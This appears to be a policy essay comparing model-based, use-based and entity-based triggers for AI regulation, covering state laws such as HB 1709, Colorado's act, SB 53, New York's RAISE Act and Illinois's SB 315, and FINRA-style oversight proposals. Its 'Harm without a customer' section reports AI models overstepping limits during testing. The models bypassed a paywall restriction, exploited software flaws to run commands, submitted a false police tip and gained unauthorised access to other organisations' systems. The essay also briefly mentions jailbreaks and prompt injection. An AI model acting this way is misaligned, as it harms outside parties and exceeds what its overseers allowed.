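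Some risks don't come from a property of any model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a developer relies on for safety. Two models can also be dangerous together even when tests of each alone find nothing alarming. For example, one of a company's models might be a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. The BIS paper gives the same reason for looking at a bank's activities together.

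These examples are a reason not to limit a law's duties to models, but a much weaker reason to reject a model-based trigger. SB 1047 had such a trigger and also protected employees who reported dangers. A law with the same trigger could require background checks or better protection for algorithms.

### HB 1709 and the job advertisement

HB 1709 covered AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments, which analyse the harm a system might do in a particular use. The bill exempted business users that met the federal definition of a small business.

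Ball and Ramakrishnan think such paperwork might be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. They object that the bill's definition of a decision also covered small choices that lead up to the final one. When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have needed an impact assessment just to post it. It might also have needed one to use a chatbot to help write the job description. The employer in their example is a small business, which the exemption would probably have covered, but the example also applies to larger employers.

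Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the bill would have slowed the adoption of AI. In their view, organizations would have had to answer technical questions that can stump even experts. Some would have given up on using AI, and in others senior management would have taken over decisions about it. They draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that economies gain from general-purpose technologies mostly when many people experiment with them. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a bill that never took effect, and they do not estimate how much adoption would have slowed.

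### Is the problem only bad drafting?

A supporter of use-based rules could reply that HB 1709 was badly written. In June 2025 Texas enacted a very different bill, HB 149, which has applied since January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. It doesn't require private employers to write impact assessments, and unequal results alone aren't enough to prove that an employer meant to discriminate. The legislature avoided most of HB 1709's burden by giving up on preventing much of the harm that bill targeted, since an algorithm can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it.

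Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, had the same basic design as HB 1709 but never came into operation. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about a person and affects the outcome.

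The table applies these definitions to an employer that is large enough for all three.

| What the AI system does | HB 1709 (never enacted) | Colorado, from 2027 | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants with no human involved | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who reviews each one and can overrule the ranking | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
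| Helps write the job description | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |

So better drafting can deal with the chatbot that helps write a job description. The social media advertisement is harder, because an algorithm that shows it to some people and not others does use personal data, and lawyers could argue about whether it affects anyone's access to the job.

Similar arguments continue in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft rules presume material influence too readily. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. At the same hearing in October, the privacy group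 EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules. Colorado's law also covers organisations of every size, including charities, so some of the burden that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan remains.

The EU has had trouble with timing too. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament and the member states had both backed the later dates by spring 2026.

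Bad drafting explains the most absurd results of HB 1709, but not all the difficulty of regulating AI uses. Three governments that tried to regulate a broad range of uses had to withdraw, replace or delay their rules.

### The case for regulating uses

Newsom made an argument for use-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and he warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Toner and Fist similarly note that problems such as algorithmic discrimination mostly don't come from the most advanced systems. A law limited to frontier developers would not help someone wrongly denied a loan by a simple scoring program.

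In a 2024 essay that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on context as well as on the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a safeguard works better where the purpose is visible, such as in the email system. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often isn't a property of a model and conclude that the law should address the developer's systems and processes, but the point supports rules for deployers at least as well.

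Another objection to use-based rules is that legislators can't foresee how people will use AI. Colorado's law addresses this by listing kinds of decisions that are much older than the technology, such as lending, housing, education and hiring. Merton similarly assumed that financial functions change more slowly than institutions. This approach fails if AI leads to harmful activities that no one has listed, which are the ones that most concern Ball and Ramakrishnan.

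The strongest objection to regulating AI uses is that some flaws form during training, where a user can't detect or repair them. A hospital that buys an AI system has no practical way to learn whether the system will deceive its operators under unusual conditions. A rule about uses can still put duties on the developer. Colorado, for example, will require developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). This disclosure will help only with flaws that the developer knows about, and a user who learned of a flaw would usually still need the developer to retrain the model.

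### Harm without a customer

Rules that apply only once a customer uses a system also come too late if it does harm while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases involving its Claude models. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

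In one case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No customer was involved in this harm, but it happened after the model's release, as Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

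There is more serious evidence of harm before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. In all four, an outside partner had built the test and Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

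Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. That supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that the developer is the one who can repair such flaws. A rule about hiring or lending would not have applied to any of the incidents in the report.

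But a developer that runs its own model is also a user of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly concede this when they say that use-based rules could address some of the risk if an AI company used its model to trade in financial markets. A legislature could similarly treat testing AI agents on the live internet as a regulated use, and require anyone who does it to isolate the test or monitor it closely.

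Such a rule would cover people whom a law on large developers would miss. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute was running it and had deliberately given it internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time.

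## How regulation of the AI developer would work

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain their proposal by comparing banks with drug companies. Once a company has shipped a pill, almost nothing it does later can make that pill more dangerous. US law therefore regulates drugs mainly product by product. A bank deposit is different because the bank has to keep providing it. Leaving aside deposit insurance, if the bank's risk controls fail overnight, a deposit that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today, even though its terms haven't changed.

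They think frontier AI is more like the deposit. Attacks on a system with hundreds of millions of users keep changing. They include jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a webpage to trick an AI agent that reads it. If the developer stops watching for new attacks, the system becomes less safe even though the model hasn't changed. Problems can also spread inside the company, for example if it uses a model with a hidden flaw to train other models or monitor its own security.

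The comparison works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are more like the pill in that the developer can't repair or withdraw the copies people already have, and a later failure at the company has little effect on those copies.

### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory text would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human abilities across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

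Taking the aim of the spending into account leaves out, for example, a drug company that spends $2 billion on models that only predict the shapes of proteins. Counting planned spending brings in newcomers sooner. A start-up that spends $200 million in 2026 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2027 would come under the law in 2027. If only past spending counted, the law wouldn't cover it until 2028, by which time it might already have released a very capable model.

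The paper estimates that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers and predicts that this group will change more slowly than the models do. It also suggests that legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a few companies.

Spending can also be hard to count. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and uses half of their capacity for research. Its research spending on chips could be $1.5 billion in the first year or $300 million in each of the five years, and the sample wording doesn't specify which. But accountants have long experience with questions like this and much less with counting training operations.

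Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration. A legislature could set a different spending threshold, count only spending on compute, or use two tests and require a company to meet one or both. It could also combine a model-based trigger with duties that cover the whole company. They think this hybrid would keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but could be a sensible step toward a fully entity-based trigger.

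### From disclosure to nuclear-style oversight

A law that uses companies as its trigger can be light or strict. A light version would make developers disclose how they train and test models, how they use them internally, and when dangerous capabilities seem to have emerged. A stricter version might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version Ball and Ramakrishnan mention would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. They favour some kind of transparency requirement but otherwise take no position, and say they might disagree about the details.

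One argument for regulating the developer is that duties are easier to write when they fall on the company. Suppose a law requires a safety disclosure for each new model. A developer takes a model it has already released, trains it a little more, connects it to a web browser and runs ten copies together. The model has barely changed, but the system may be able to do much more. A law that counts every small change as a new model will create excessive paperwork for developers, while one that counts only large changes to the model will miss this system.

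A law could avoid the question by requiring that a current, published model spec cover every model or system a developer offers to the public. A model spec describes how a model should behave in important situations. The developer could publish one spec for everything or twenty separate ones. The browser-using system would need to be covered whether or not anyone called it new.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest treating safety disclosures similarly. A developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as "substantial", but the argument would be about the danger rather than the meaning of "model".

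This advantage comes from how the legislature writes the duty, so it doesn't require an entity-based trigger. A law could use training compute to decide which developers it covers and then require them to publish specs for everything they offer.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Three states have adopted a hybrid of this kind. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, take effect on 1 January 2027.

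The three laws use the same thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), more than $500 million in gross revenue from any business in the previous calendar year. Companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

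All three laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model, which settles one of the questions about how to measure training compute. They don't mention synthetic data or crashed runs.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. The usual deadline for incident reports is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

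Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. Illinois is the first state to also require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028. A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would require audits nationally, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

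The laws only partly avoid the question of what counts as a new model. They leave much of it to large developers, who must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

### Three invented companies

The table compares the triggers using three invented companies. The research lab's model cost more than $100 million to train, so it meets both tests in the final version of SB 1047. The last column shows whether each company would be a large frontier developer under SB 53.

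| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | SB 53, stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research lab:** no revenue, $1.5 billion of research spending, a 2 × 10^26 model | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Efficient company:** $800 million of revenue, $300 million of research spending, a highly capable 3 × 10^25 model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Small open-weight lab:** $10 million of revenue, $40 million of research spending, a 5 × 10^24 model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

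The research lab trained the largest model in the table, but its revenue is too low for SB 53's stricter tier. It must still publish release reports and report incidents, but the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

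New York's original test would have covered the lab. According to JD Supra, it defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A draft federal law from June 2026 would also set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a lab with no revenue would probably fall outside both tiers.

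None of the three triggers covers a smaller company that builds a capable model efficiently. A spending threshold would cover a model like o1-mini if a very large developer made it, because the law would apply to everything that developer did. But if a company that spent less than the threshold made an equally capable model, the law would not apply.

Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic itself would be covered. The research lab would qualify through its spending, and the efficient company would qualify through its revenue if enough of it came from AI, but the small lab would still not be covered.

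Under the state laws, revenue may also increasingly decide which companies have the stricter duties, as more of them meet the compute test. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Duties that concern one release, or the whole company

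Under the BIS definition, a rule's type depends on what it constrains, regardless of who must obey it. Many of the duties in an entity-based AI law would therefore be activity-based. For example, a duty to test each model before release would be activity-based even if it applied only to large developers, because it constrains individual releases. A cap on mortgage size that applies only to banks is activity-based for the same reason, since it constrains individual loans.

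An entity-based duty would connect different parts of the developer's work, much as a capital requirement ties a bank's lending to its funding. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and uses it only internally. The danger depends on what the model can do, which employees can use it, how well the company protects it from theft, and which other systems the model can control. A rule could allow wider internal use only if the company had stronger security and closer checks on its staff.

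The frameworks that the three states require fall in between. They must cover ten topics, including security, internal governance and internal use, but a developer could write about each separately. The clearest connection between the topics is the requirement to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

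Anthropic proposes something closer to an entity-based duty in the BIS sense. A developer would have to publish a report at least every six months on the overall risk from its models. This report could reveal a danger that comes from combining two models, such as a capable agent and a weaker model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Separate reports on each release might easily miss that danger.

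### Splitting the company

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing itself into smaller companies. One that spends $1.5 billion on research, for example, could set up three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", holding owners responsible for a company when they have abused its separate legal status. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

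The state laws already count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should make it harder for two companies to share a training run and claim that neither is the developer. California's SB 53 has no such definition.

This works well against sham subsidiaries but less well for partnerships between independent companies. Suppose a lab spends $900 million on research, and a cloud company gives it $300 million worth of computing time in exchange for a minority stake. The lab has used $1.2 billion of resources but spent only $900 million in cash, and the cloud company doesn't control it. A statute would have to specify whether computing time received in exchange for equity counts.

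### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that their trigger covers too few developers. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a model well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and its developer might spend far less than $1 billion. They concede that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate. California's legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require more legislation.

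Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced developers will still need special rules, because their systems may deceive people in new ways or make familiar dangers worse. For models behind the frontier, they say they have no very good answer. A second entity-based law with a lower threshold might work if only a manageable number of companies made dangerous models of this kind, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

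### A FINRA for AI

A law on frontier developers also needs a body to apply it. Several proposals from 2026 borrow the structure of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a similar body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July, which Sam Altman of OpenAI called "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

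*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more detailed design. American companies with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join a FINRA-style organization, and the government supervisor could add others that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. The supervisor would also control the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. Staff would examine a developer's practices from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and would test models that the developer uses only internally. This is another hybrid, because a model triggers membership but the oversight covers much of the company's work.

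The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to giving one private body so much power. If the body could expel a developer or block a release, it could decide which companies stayed in business. US courts allow private bodies to use such powers only under government supervision. But close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. In the securities industry, for example, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over self-regulatory bodies in 1975.

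The Cato Institute would prefer several specialised evaluators, each supervised by an agency that already knows the risk. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise an evaluator for cybersecurity, and the health department might supervise one for biology. The government would make, or promptly review, any decision to punish a developer or stop a release. This would limit the power of any single private body, but it would also divide the examination that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep together. The capable agent and the weaker model with knowledge of biology might each pass their tests, and no evaluator would be clearly responsible for assessing what the developer could do with both.
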